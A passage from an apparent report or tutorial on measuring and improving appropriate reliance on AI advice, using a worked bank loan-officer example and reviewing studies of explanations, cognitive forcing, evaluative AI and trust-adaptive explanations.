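| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the model was right | 24/48 = 50% | 36/48 = 75% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept ÷ cases where only the officer was right | 21/28 = 75% | 14/28 = 50% |

A designer who looked only at the first two rows would miss that officers now abandon 14 of their own right answers, up from 7. Those rows show officers agreeing with the model more, making better decisions, and beating the model's 80% accuracy.

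The agreement rate is the least informative of these measures. Officers already agreed with the model on 124 applications before they saw its advice, so an officer whose judgments happen to match the model's will score highly without trusting it. The rate also doesn't show which recommendations officers followed. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person follows 7 of its recommendations. The person makes 10 right decisions if those are the 7 right recommendations, but only 4 if they include all 3 wrong ones.

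The switching rate excludes cases where the officer and the AI agreed from the start, but it counts good and bad switches together. Over-reliance and under-reliance rates separate right advice from wrong, but they don't account for the officer's initial judgment. Of the 19 wrong recommendations that officers accepted when shown no explanation, 12 matched mistakes the officers had already made.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). They argue that it matters morally whether AI advice led someone to make a mistake or the person would have made it anyway. The person's initial decision, the AI's recommendation and the person's final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. They exclude the four in which the person and the AI agreed at first,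 because nobody can observe whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. RAIR and RSR cover the other four. In the formulas given in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), a case counts in the denominator whatever the person finally decides.

Because of this exclusion, RAIR and RSR would not reflect any benefit from explanations in the 12 applications where the officer and the model are both wrong. For example, an odd-looking explanation might make the officer think again.

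A low RSR is also not always the officer's fault. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may be able to spot, from random ones, which follow no pattern. If all the model's errors were random, the best policy would be to follow whichever party is more accurate on average. An officer who always followed the model would have an RSR of zero but still get 160 applications right, more than the officers without explanations did.

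Real studies have produced results like those in the loan example. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher when explanations included examples than when they contained only feature attributions. RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. These confidence intervals are wide, but the changes go in opposite directions. Averaging RAIR and RSR would hide such a pattern, as in the loan example, where the average is 62.5% in both groups.

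### Separating better judgement from greater willingness

Officers with explanations follow more right advice and more wrong advice. To find out whether they have become any better at telling the two apart, the bank can use *signal detection theory*, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise. Here the signal is that the model is right and the officer wrong. Switching to right advice is a hit, and switching to wrong advice is a false alarm, so the hit rate is RAIR and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between them:

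*d′ = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR)*

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75% and −0.67 for 25%.

- Without explanations, d′ = z(50%) − z(25%) = 0 + 0.67 = 0.67.
- With explanations, d′ = z(75%) − z(50%) = 0.67 − 0 = 0.67.

The officers' sensitivity has not changed, but their *criterion* has fallen from 0.34 to −0.34. The criterion measures how much it takes to make them switch, and is calculated as minus the average of the two z values. Its fall means that officers have gone from being reluctant to switch to being eager to. If the explanations had raised RAIR to 75% and left RSR at 75%, d′ would have doubled to 1.35.

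The same conclusion follows without the normal curve. If officers had chosen at random which of the 76 disagreements to switch in, they would have made about 148 right decisions with 31 switches and about 153 with 50. Their actual totals, 157 and 162, were each about nine higher. The explanations added five right decisions only because officers deferred more often to a model that was right in 48 of the 76 disagreements. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an intervention can raise accuracy in this way, solely by making people follow more advice.

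The gain in appropriate reliance in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* may be a real example of this, because the study detected no difference between the effect of explanations on whether people followed right advice and their effect on whether people followed wrong advice.

Sensitivity also has limitations. Its formula assumes that officers' impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, and it gives no finite value when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. d′ may also be positive even if officers learn nothing from the explanation, because they may feel less sure about the applications they got wrong and so switch more often on those. The bank should therefore judge an explanation by how much it raises d′ compared with advice alone. d′ also does not reflect what the mistakes cost.

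### Comparing people with the best possible decision-maker

Guo and colleagues measure what officers lose by using the advice imperfectly. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the officer's first answer and the model's, and must choose one of them. This person's score depends on how much they know:

- The *baseline* is the score from always choosing the party that is better on average. For the bank this is the model, with 160 right decisions.
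- The *benchmark* is the best score from choosing case by case. If a perfect reader could always tell who was right, it would be 112 + 48 + 28 = 188.

Combining officer and model could add at most the difference of 28 decisions. Guo and colleagues define *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which someone follows the AI. The best level here is 48 out of 76, or 63%. Officers follow the model 41% of the time without explanations and 66% with them.

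The framework then divides the officers' shortfall into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate them, one works out how well a perfect reader would do if they had to follow the model exactly as often as the officers did.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
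| Benchmark | 188 | 188 |
| Perfect reader who switches as often as the officers | 171 | 186 |
| Officers' actual score | 157 | 162 |
| Reliance loss | 17 | 2 |
| Discrimination loss | 14 | 24 |

The officers now follow the model about as often as they should, and nearly all of the remaining loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Discrimination loss has grown even though d′ is unchanged, because discrimination loss counts lost decisions, and officers who switch more often have more chances to switch wrongly. It therefore doesn't measure skill alone.

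This division shows that, without explanations, officers follow the model too rarely overall and are poor at choosing when to follow it. That finding resolves a contradiction in how researchers often describe reliance. The officers do better than they would alone but worse than the model, which suggests that they follow it too little. They also accept nearly half of its wrong recommendations, which suggests that they follow it too much.

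Guo and colleagues found a similar problem when they reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations did not significantly improve performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from failing to tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations could include information about when the AI is likely to be right, as well as how it reaches its decisions.

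Their framework also allows for mistakes that cost different amounts. Suppose that in all 76 disagreements the model recommends approval and a cautious officer would refuse. A default costs the bank £400, and turning away a good customer costs £100. Without explanations, the disagreements lead to 7 defaults and 24 lost customers, which cost £5,200. With explanations, they lead to 14 defaults and 12 lost customers, which cost £6,800. Explanations improve accuracy, because total mistakes fall from 31 to 26, but they leave the bank £1,600 worse off.

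The benchmark is harder to calculate for real data than for an invented example. A score of 188 is possible only if someone could know from the file who would lose their job next year. Guo and colleagues treat such a score as an upper limit. They get a lower limit by grouping similar cases, finding the best choice for each group and testing those choices on cases they had held back. Both calculations require researchers to know the right answers and how serious each mistake is.

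### What published studies have measured

Researchers have not settled on one approach. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, chosen from 729 search results. They found three views of what the term means:

- Ten studies took the *traditional* view, which asks whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice.
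- Ten took Schemmer and colleagues' *appropriateness* view, with RAIR and RSR.
- Two took the *dominance* view, which asks whether the AI's influence made people's decisions better or worse.

The choice affects how a study counts the same event. When an officer and the model make the same mistake and the officer sticks to it, this counts as over-reliance under the traditional view, is left out under the appropriateness view, and counts as "detrimental reliance" under the dominance view. The same term can also be calculated in different ways. The review's appendix defines over-reliance as right answers changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements. On that definition, officers without explanations have an over-reliance rate of 9% (7 out of 76), although they accept 47.5% of the wrong advice. Readers who compare rates across studies therefore need to check the denominators.

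Of the interventions in these studies, Raees and Papangelis coded seven as positive, five as negative and six as having no explicit effect. Second opinions and designs that make people think harder tended to help. Their summary lists explanations based on examples or features among the interventions with no effect.

It is unclear how far this applies to a bank. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers paid to do small online tasks. At least two studies used loan data without recruiting loan officers. Seven simulated the AI. Most measured single interactions rather than how reliance developed over time, and more measured over-reliance than under-reliance. Almost all the tasks had one right answer, so the metrics may not suit generative AI, whose output can be partly right or useful only to some people.

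### Whether deciding first changes the result

RAIR, RSR and the switching rate all require people to decide once before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies used this two-step procedure. Some researchers also recommend it for reducing over-reliance, because it forces people to think for themselves. If they are right, the procedure changes the behaviour it is used to measure.

Spillner and colleagues tested this in their experiment on student dropout. They randomly assigned participants to see the AI's prediction either immediately or after making their own decision, and either with or without an explanation. Each participant judged the same 15 students. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong about four of the students so that its accuracy, 73%, would be close to what people could achieve.

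The study found no evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance. People who decided first accepted wrong advice significantly more often (β = 0.46, p = 0.001). Their accuracy rose from 67% before the advice to about the AI's own level afterwards, so they did little to improve on the AI's accuracy. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance.

The procedure did change how explanations affected stated trust. Among people who decided before seeing the prediction, average trust was higher with explanations than without (3.34 compared with 3.20 on the five-point scale). Among those who saw the prediction immediately, it was lower (3.09 compared with 3.25). A bank that tested explanations with one procedure and then used the other could draw the wrong conclusion about officers' trust.

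The finding on over-reliance depends on only four wrong predictions. The student records were real, but the participants only imagined working in a student support office, and their decisions had no consequences. The errors were random, so the explanations could not have exposed a weakness in the AI's reasoning. Earlier studies also found the opposite. In one, veterinary radiologists who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI. The effect of deciding first therefore seems to vary, so a bank should test its officers with the procedure they will actually use.

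If officers will normally see the recommendation at once, the bank can therefore measure over-reliance and under-reliance but not RAIR or RSR. Guo and colleagues describe a design that could help, in which people judge all the cases alone before judging them again with the AI. If the bank left a few weeks between the two sessions, officers would be less likely to remember their first answers. The bank would still have to allow for the possibility that they judge differently on different days.

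### A study protocol

The following plan would give the bank a fair chance of detecting whether an explanation improves officers' judgement.

1. **Write down what counts as success.** The explanation passes if d′ is higher with it than without it, and the cost of mistakes does not rise. The bank should also report RAIR and RSR separately, with margins of error, and analyse questionnaire answers as a separate outcome.

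2. **Run a pilot without explanations.** This shows how often officers and the model are right, alone and together. If they nearly always make the same mistakes, or the model is almost always the better of the two, there is little for an explanation to improve.

3. **Include enough wrong advice.** In the example, only 14% of applications count toward RSR, so an officer who judges 20 will meet about three. To estimate RSR to within 10 percentage points, the bank needs about 96 such cases in each group, or nearly 700 decisions. That means about 35 officers judging 20 applications each, and more in practice because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. With only 200 decisions per group, the margin of error on d′ would be about ±0.6, too wide to show that it had stayed the same. The bank could add extra wrong recommendations, but officers might then become warier than the real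 model deserves. The wrong recommendations should be the model's own errors, since invented ones may have no flawed reasoning behind them for an explanation to show.

4. **Use an AI-only control.** One group should see the model's recommendation with no explanation, to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. The bank should also compare every group with the model's score when nobody overrules it. If officers with explanations score lower than that, the bank needs some other reason to have them overrule the model.

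5. **Add a placebo explanation.** A third group should see something that looks like an explanation but has no connection with the case, such as a bar chart of reasons taken from another application. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people followed the AI more when it came with even a random heatmap. If the real explanation does no better than the placebo, officers are responding to its appearance. The bank should use only past applications for this, and tell officers about the placebo afterwards.

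6. **Test the people who will use the system.** Loan officers know things that crowd workers do not, and they may notice a poor reason that a novice would accept. They should work on realistic files, under their usual time pressure, with something at stake in getting the answers right. A small study of officers can follow a larger one with novices, but the bank should not assume that the results will carry over.

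7. **Measure more than once.** Officers should return for several sessions, and in one of them the bank should use a version of the model that is less accurate for a known group, such as self-employed applicants. At the end of each session, officers estimate how many of the next 100 recommendations will be right for that group and for everyone else. If their trust is calibrated, the first estimate should fall by about as much as the model's accuracy has, and the second should stay where it was.

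## Designing around how people use explanations

Once the bank can measure whether officers tell good advice from bad, it has to decide what to show them, which depends on how they use explanations. Officers might use an explanation to answer a question, to learn where the model fails, to decide whether checking the advice is worth the effort, or to test an idea of their own. Their existing trust in the model may also affect whether they consider the explanation at all. Researchers have built a theory on each of these five possibilities, and the theories lead to different screen designs.

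Several of the tests are easier to read in terms of the *gap*, which is the share of right advice that people follow minus the share of wrong advice that they follow. Someone who follows everything, follows nothing or chooses at random has a gap of zero. In the earlier example of 76 disagreements between officers and the model, the gap was 25 points both with and without explanations.

### Answering the question the user asked

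The computer scientist Tim Miller argued in 2019 that explanations of AI should follow what philosophers and psychologists know about explanations between people (recounted in Kornowicz, 2024, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*). AI explanations should be *contrastive*, because someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. They should be *selective*, because people want one or two causes, not the full list. And they should be *social*, meaning that they fit the listener and the situation.

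Suppose the model recommends refusing an applicant when the officer expected approval. A full feature attribution might list eleven inputs. A contrastive and selective explanation would be that repayments would take 45% of the applicant's income, and that the model would have recommended approval below 40%. If the officer is wondering why a similar applicant got a loan last week, a useful answer would give the differences between the two files. An officer who already knows that the applicant is self-employed does not need to read it again.

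This theory aims for what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, which comes from understanding the model's reasons and finding them sound. Choosing which reasons to show is the risky part. If the designer keeps the reasons that officers find most natural, and these don't include the model's reliance on the applicant's postcode, the explanation omits the detail that would have exposed a bad recommendation. It is safer to select reasons by their influence on the output and let the officer ask for more.

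Conversation is an obvious way to do this, because the user can say what they want to know. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested it on loan approval. The 306 participants each judged ten applications alone, then saw an AI's advice and decided again. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. Another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including a feature attribution and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Two groups got the same explanations through a chat with set questions, and for one of these groups the chat also brought up the three features the user had named as most important. The last group typed questions to an agent built on the language model GPT-4.

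| | Right advice followed (RAIR) | Wrong advice followed (1 − RSR) | Gap | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 43% | −8 | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 71% | −21 | 65% | 34 min |
| Chat with set questions | 60% | 77% | −17 | 67% | 52 min |
| Chat about the user's own criteria | 52% | 74% | −22 | 64% | 45 min |
| Language-model agent | 48% | 89% | −41 | 63% | 62 min |

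All four explanation interfaces made people significantly more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice. The differences in accuracy were not significant, and no group's average accuracy reached the AI's 70%. People who talked to the language model did worst at keeping their right answers, and were worse than the other explanation groups at identifying which features most influenced the AI. He and colleagues suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

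The figures for wrong advice are rough because each person's score depends on very few cases. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, ten applications contain about three errors. The participants were mostly people without a background in machine learning, not loan officers. The dashboard offered contrastive explanations too, so the experiment did not compare them with other kinds. Its results are better evidence against conversation as a cure for over-reliance than against Miller's account of what people want to know.

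### Teaching users where the system fails

The psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues put more weight on what users learn over time. They argue that a good explanation improves the user's *mental model*, an internal picture of how a system works that lets the user predict what it will do. Trust should then vary with the situation, so that an officer who knows the model's strengths and limits trusts it on some applications and doubts it on others. A designer who accepts this theory would spend less effort on individual explanations and more on training that includes error rates for different groups, examples of typical failures, and practice cases with answers. The designer could test the result by asking officers to predict which new applications the model will get wrong.

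Knowledge of this kind can be worth more than an explanation of each case. Suppose the bank's model is right on 88% of salaried applicants and 56% of self-employed ones, and that 750 of every 1,000 applicants are salaried. It is then right on 660 + 140 = 800 applicants, the same 80% overall accuracy used so far. If a check costs £20 and finds every error, and each uncaught error costs £100, officers who know these accuracy rates should accept the advice on salaried applicants and check the rest. The 90 errors among salaried applicants cost £9,000 and the 250 checks cost £5,000, for a total of £14,000. Checking only the applications whose explanations looked odd cost £15,200 in the earlier example.

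The experiment in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* shows how such training can fail. In it, 418 people in the UK judged an AI's predictions about skin lesions. Before they started, one group saw no example predictions, and three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. The fifth group also learned that small changes in an image's rotation, sharpness or brightness could greatly change the prediction. Everyone then rated 15 predictions from one of five sets that differed in how well the AI performed.

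Learning about the limitation had little effect. It made a reliable difference to trust in individual predictions only when compared with the group that had seen no examples, and the differences were inconsistent. It had no reliable effect on trust in the system as a whole once the researchers controlled for people's general tendency to trust AI. Participants also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

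The researchers conclude that the predictions people saw mattered more than the training they received beforehand. On average, the set of predictions accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual predictions and the AI's actual performance, while training accounted for about 3%. But part of that 31% doesn't depend on people noticing differences in quality. If everyone rated every prediction 0.70, their ratings would be close to the truth for a set with 70% accuracy and far from it for a set with 90%. The sets accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves, which suggests that people noticed quality only a little.

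The experiment made learning difficult because only the researchers knew the true diagnoses, so participants could not find out which predictions were wrong. The limitation was also hard to apply, because someone looking at a single image cannot easily tell whether a slight rotation would have changed the result. A loan officer, by contrast, can see at once that an applicant is self-employed. He et al. cite an earlier study by Chiang and Yin in which a tutorial about an AI's limitations reduced over-reliance. A bank should therefore disclose weaknesses that officers can recognise in the file in front of them, and let them practise on old loans whose outcomes it can reveal.

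### Making a check worth the effort

Officers may understand the model's limits well and still not check its advice. In Kornowicz's summary, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) theorise that over-reliance can be a strategic choice. Users weigh the effort of engaging with a recommendation and its explanation against the benefit they expect, and may accept the advice because thinking about it does not seem worth the effort.

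The officer's calculation has the same form as the bank's rule for when to check, but it uses the officer's time and effort instead of the bank's costs. Suppose a check takes 12 minutes, and the officer would do up to 40 minutes of extra work to avoid signing a wrong decision. If the advice is wrong 20% of the time and a check finds every error, the check is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8 minutes to the officer, who therefore skips it. The bank may want the officer to check. If an uncaught error cost the bank £400, each £20 check would save it 0.2 × £400 = £80 on average.

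An explanation changes the officer's choice if it makes checking quicker. If it points to the two lines of a bank statement that the recommendation depends on, the check might take 5 minutes, and the officer gains by doing it. An explanation that takes 3 minutes to read and gives the officer nothing to check raises the total time from 12 minutes to 15. Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they help them verify the advice. "The form says £3,100 a month, but the statement shows £2,400" helps the officer do this, while the attribution "income raised the risk" does not. Links to evidence are not always enough. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, criticises earlier explanations that cited sources without explaining how they supported the prediction.

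The goal under this theory is trust that remains after users have checked the advice. If making checks easier is not enough, a designer can use *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts the user's quick acceptance of advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) lists four versions. The system can show its recommendation only on request, only after the user has made a first decision, or only after a 30-second delay, or it can show the explanation without ever showing the recommendation.

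Buçinca and colleagues introduced cognitive forcing to research on AI advice in 2021. Their designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but did not improve overall performance. Users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a bank that chose between screens by asking officers which they liked would tend to reject the most effective ones at reducing over-reliance. Cognitive forcing does not always reduce over-reliance, however. Spillner and colleagues found that people who decided first accepted more wrong advice.

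Making users put in more effort does not necessarily make them more accurate. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with one of six additions, each tested on 18 people. With the suggestion alone, participants gave up 94 of the 203 correct answers they had started with on questions where the AI was wrong. Accuracy rose significantly when participants could see the AI's confidence and their own (p = 0.004). It did not rise significantly when they had to give feedback on the AI's output (p = 0.674) or answer questions that prompted them to reflect (p = 0.302).

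The people who gave feedback engaged more, by the study's measure, but did not make better decisions, perhaps because nothing on the screen helped them check whether the suggestion was right. With 18 people per group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Research on effort also depends heavily on who takes part, because paid online participants have reasons to finish quickly. Raees and Papangelis note that low-effort answers may prevent a study from capturing how people rely on AI.

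### Showing evidence without a recommendation

Miller proposes a more radical change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He argues that decision support should fit the way people already make decisions, which is to narrow the options to a few hypotheses and then look for evidence for and against each. Starting with a single recommendation encourages people to judge that recommendation when they should be judging the case.

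Miller calls his alternative *evaluative AI*. The system may rule out unlikely options, but it does not have to recommend one. The user picks a hypothesis, and the system shows evidence for and against it. At the bank, an officer could ask for evidence that an applicant would repay and evidence that they would default. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for images of skin lesions, showing evidence for and against each diagnosis. The aim is for people to trust particular pieces of evidence rather than rely on a recommendation. According to Kornowicz, Miller intends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes.

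Le and colleagues calculate the evidence with a measure called *weight of evidence*:

*weight of a fact for a hypothesis = log (how often the fact occurs when the hypothesis is true ÷ how often it occurs when the hypothesis is false)*

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. For the hypothesis that an applicant would repay, three facts might have these weights:

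| Fact about the applicant | Among people who repay | Among people who default | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years in the same job | 40% | 20% | +0.69 |
| A missed payment last year | 10% | 30% | −1.10 |
| Low existing debt | 50% | 40% | +0.22 |

The weights add up to −0.18, which multiplies the odds of repayment by 0.83. If three in four applicants repay, the odds start at 3 to 1 and fall to 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%. Le and colleagues also allow the decision-maker to discount a fact, which is not possible with a bare recommendation. If the officer knows that the applicant missed the payment while in hospital, they can give that fact no weight. The total becomes +0.92, the odds rise to 7.5 to 1, and the probability of repayment is 88%.

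Adding weights in this way assumes that the facts are independent among people who repay, and among those who default. If long employment and low debt tend to go together, the sum counts some of the same evidence twice. When only two outcomes are possible, every fact that supports repayment also counts equally against default, so an officer can add up the bars and work out roughly what the model would have recommended. Hiding the recommendation therefore makes less difference for a loan officer than for a doctor with five possible diagnoses.

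Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about six. When people saw its prediction and the evidence for it, their answers matched 82.2% of right predictions and 73.9% of wrong ones, a gap of 8.3 points. When people saw evidence about all three prices but no prediction, their answers matched 75.6% of right predictions and 53.3% of wrong ones, a gap of 22.3 points. This second group took no longer and gave slightly more accurate probability estimates. A third group saw the evidence for the AI's prediction but not the prediction, and their answers matched only 58.8% of right predictions, probably because evidence is hard to use when people don't know what it is evidence for.

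The larger gap suggests better judgement, not only less agreement. But nobody in the experiment worked without AI, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the evidence and how much from letting people judge the facts on their own. Evidence can also mislead, like a recommendation. For one house whose correct price was high, all the evidence supported a medium price, and everyone who saw it in a follow-up experiment chose medium.

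Kornowicz included a group without AI and found no significant improvement from evaluative AI. His participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the chance that each person earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. They had to click a button to see the evidence for or against, and engaged with it only superficially. In Le and colleagues' experiment, the evidence was already on the screen. The theory of effort could explain the different results, since even a click takes effort, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

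Measuring accuracy alone may also miss a change in how people decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a particular theme was present in word puzzles, some with help from an AI that was 70% accurate. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who received recommendations, people who received evidence without recommendations and people who worked alone. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, whether or not they also saw an explanation. People who received only evidence had about the same threshold as people who worked alone, but took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received a recommendation without an explanation.

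Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias". At the bank, the equivalent would be officers requiring less proof before calling an applicant a bad risk, which would mean more undeserved refusals. A lower threshold is not always worse, though. The participants were generally reluctant to say that a theme was present, and whether they should have been less reluctant depends on how common themes were and how harmful each kind of mistake was. Benk and Miller also report that expertise did not protect against the bias, but their participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of the task, not professionals.

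He and colleagues' chat about the user's own criteria also borrowed from evaluative AI, but did no better than the ordinary chat. Because it still showed the AI's recommendation, it did not test Miller's main proposal. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose building evaluative AI on computational argumentation, which represents evidence as arguments that support or attack one another. Users could then contest a particular argument, and several AI systems could argue about the same hypothesis. The paper is a research agenda and includes no user tests.

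### Adapting to the user's trust

All the designs so far could show every officer the same screen. Other researchers think the right explanation depends on the state of the person reading it. Akula, Liu and colleagues (2019) built an early system of this kind for image recognition, *X-ToM*, named after *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others believe. A user asks the system questions to work out what a blurred picture shows, such as whether a person is walking or running. The system answers by sharpening small parts of the picture, and chooses each next part based on its estimate of what the user has understood. The full system needed an average of 10.5 of these hints per picture, compared with 28 for a version without the estimate.

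Akula and colleagues aimed for "justified" trust, both positive and negative, and measured it by asking people which parts of new images the machine would recognise correctly and which it would get wrong. They assigned 120 people from a university's psychology subject pool to three groups: one used X-ToM, one saw only the machine's answers, and one saw the answers with *saliency maps*, feature attributions that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The X-ToM group predicted the machine's performance significantly better than the other two groups, and the group with saliency maps did no better than the group that saw only answers.

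That result measures how well participants understood the machine. One of the paper's measures is called "reliance", but participants never had to decide whether to follow advice. X-ToM also had an advantage over saliency maps because it was built to explain the three recognition processes that the test covered.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, adapted explanations to users' trust in the AI and measured how people used its advice. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

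Trust predicted whether people accepted the AI's answer. When doctors disagreed with the AI at first, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. Across levels of trust, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was 0.80 to 0.95. This looks much stronger than the 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found, partly because Srinivasan and Thomason averaged many decisions at each level of trust. Averaging removes most of the variation between people and cases.

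Their design pushes against the user's current attitude. If trust is below 5, the system explains why its answer may be right. If trust is above 8, it gives a *counter-explanation*, a reason why its answer may be wrong. The aim is for users to consider each piece of advice carefully whatever they feel about the AI. The researchers tested this with 30 people per group for science questions and 20 doctors per group for diagnosis:

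- At low trust, supporting explanations cut under-reliance by 13–31% and total inappropriate reliance by 9–38%, depending on the task.
- At high trust, counter-explanations cut over-reliance by 10–23% and total inappropriate reliance by 19–36%.
- A compulsory pause of 10 seconds at high trust also reduced over-reliance. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help at low trust. (It was not thinking.)

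Doctors became less accurate when every diagnosis came with a supporting explanation. A bank that explains every recommendation in the same way may have a similar problem.

Total inappropriate reliance is the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate, which equals 100 points minus the gap. In a further experiment with a real language model, the total fell from 83.5% to 68.2% at moments of low or high trust. The gap therefore rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points, so people became better at telling right advice from wrong. Those with high trust still accepted 42.4% of the wrong answers they had at first disagreed with, down from 56.4%.

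This would be difficult to do at the bank. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, while a loan officer may wait years to see a default. Participants also rated their trust 30 times. When the researchers tried to infer trust from past interactions instead, none of their methods scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found.

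Users can also trust a model highly without trusting it too much. If a model is right 95% of the time, an officer who rates their trust at 9 out of 10 may be well calibrated, and constant counter-explanations could lead them to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest that future systems compare trust with the AI's reliability. They also warn that a system able to model users' trust could manipulate them, and want designers to tell users about it.

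### Choosing a design for the loan officer

Suppose a self-employed caterer applies for £8,000 and the model would refuse. The five theories suggest quite different screens:

| Theory | What the officer would see | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | "Refuse", with the one or two facts that made the difference between refusal and approval | A tidy answer leaves out the faulty reason |
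| Mental model | "Refuse", with a reminder that the model is right on 56% of self-employed applicants | The officer cannot tell which of these refusals are wrong |
| Effort | "Refuse", after a pause, with the bank statement open at the relevant lines | The officer finds it tiresome and clicks through |
| Testing hypotheses | No recommendation, but evidence for repayment and for default | The officer ignores a model that is better than they are |
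| Adapting to trust | "Refuse", with reasons for or against it depending on the officer's trust | The bank misjudges the officer's trust |

Some of these ideas combine easily. For example, the bank can disclose the model's weakness with self-employed applicants and also open the bank statement at the right place. Other ideas conflict, such as selective explanations, which save the officer effort, and cognitive forcing, which adds to it. If explanations adapt to each officer's trust, two officers can see opposite arguments about the same application, so the bank would have to record which version each of them saw in case an auditor or applicant asks.

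The sharpest conflict is over whether to show the recommendation at all, and the answer depends heavily on the model's accuracy. In Le and colleagues' experiment, hiding the prediction reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 points and with right ones by 6.6 points. This helped overall because half the predictions were wrong. If officers behaved the same way, hiding the recommendation would help only when the model was right less than about 76% of the time. Above that level, they would miss out on more right advice than wrong advice.

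Applied to the bank's 1,000 applications, the same rates would lead to these numbers of mistakes:

| | Recommendation shown | Evidence only | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 salaried applicants (model right on 88%) | 184 | 209 | 90 |
| 250 self-employed applicants (model right on 56%) | 106 | 93 | 110 |
| All applicants | 290 | 302 | 200 |

On these figures, salaried and self-employed applicants call for different rules. Evidence without a recommendation helps with self-employed applicants, where the model is weak. With salaried applicants, officers do best to follow the model unless they find a specific error, but both screens lead them to overrule it far too often. If they followed the model on salaried applicants and used evidence alone on self-employed applicants, they would make 90 + 93 = 183 mistakes, fewer than the model makes by itself.

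The rates come from members of the public who were guessing house prices, so the bank should not expect these exact numbers. Loan officers may overrule good advice less often, or have information about farmers and caterers that the model lacks. The table shows that the bank first needs to find out how accurate the model is for each group that officers can recognise, and how often officers are right about the same people without the model.

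A bank could then compare all five designs directly, which none of these experiments did. At about 700 decisions per group, a trial of the five designs and an advice-only group would take 4,200 decisions, or at least 210 officers judging 20 applications each. Few banks could spare that many officers. A smaller trial could give every officer the error rates for each group of applicants, then compare showing the recommendation with showing only the evidence on self-employed applicants. That would need about 70 officers and would test the choice on which the theories differ most.

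## Explaining the predictions of a black-box model

When the bank's model is a neural network or a collection of hundreds of decision trees, any reasons or evidence on the officer's screen must come from a post-hoc method. The bank can divide the score among the inputs, search for a change that would reverse the recommendation, look up similar past applicants, or show how confident the model is. These methods differ in how much they help the officer judge whether the recommendation is right.

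One applicant can illustrate all four. She earns £30,000 a year and owes £10,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model uses only income and debt. It estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, from 0 to 1, and recommends refusing anyone who scores below 0.50. She scores 0.45, so it recommends refusing her.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

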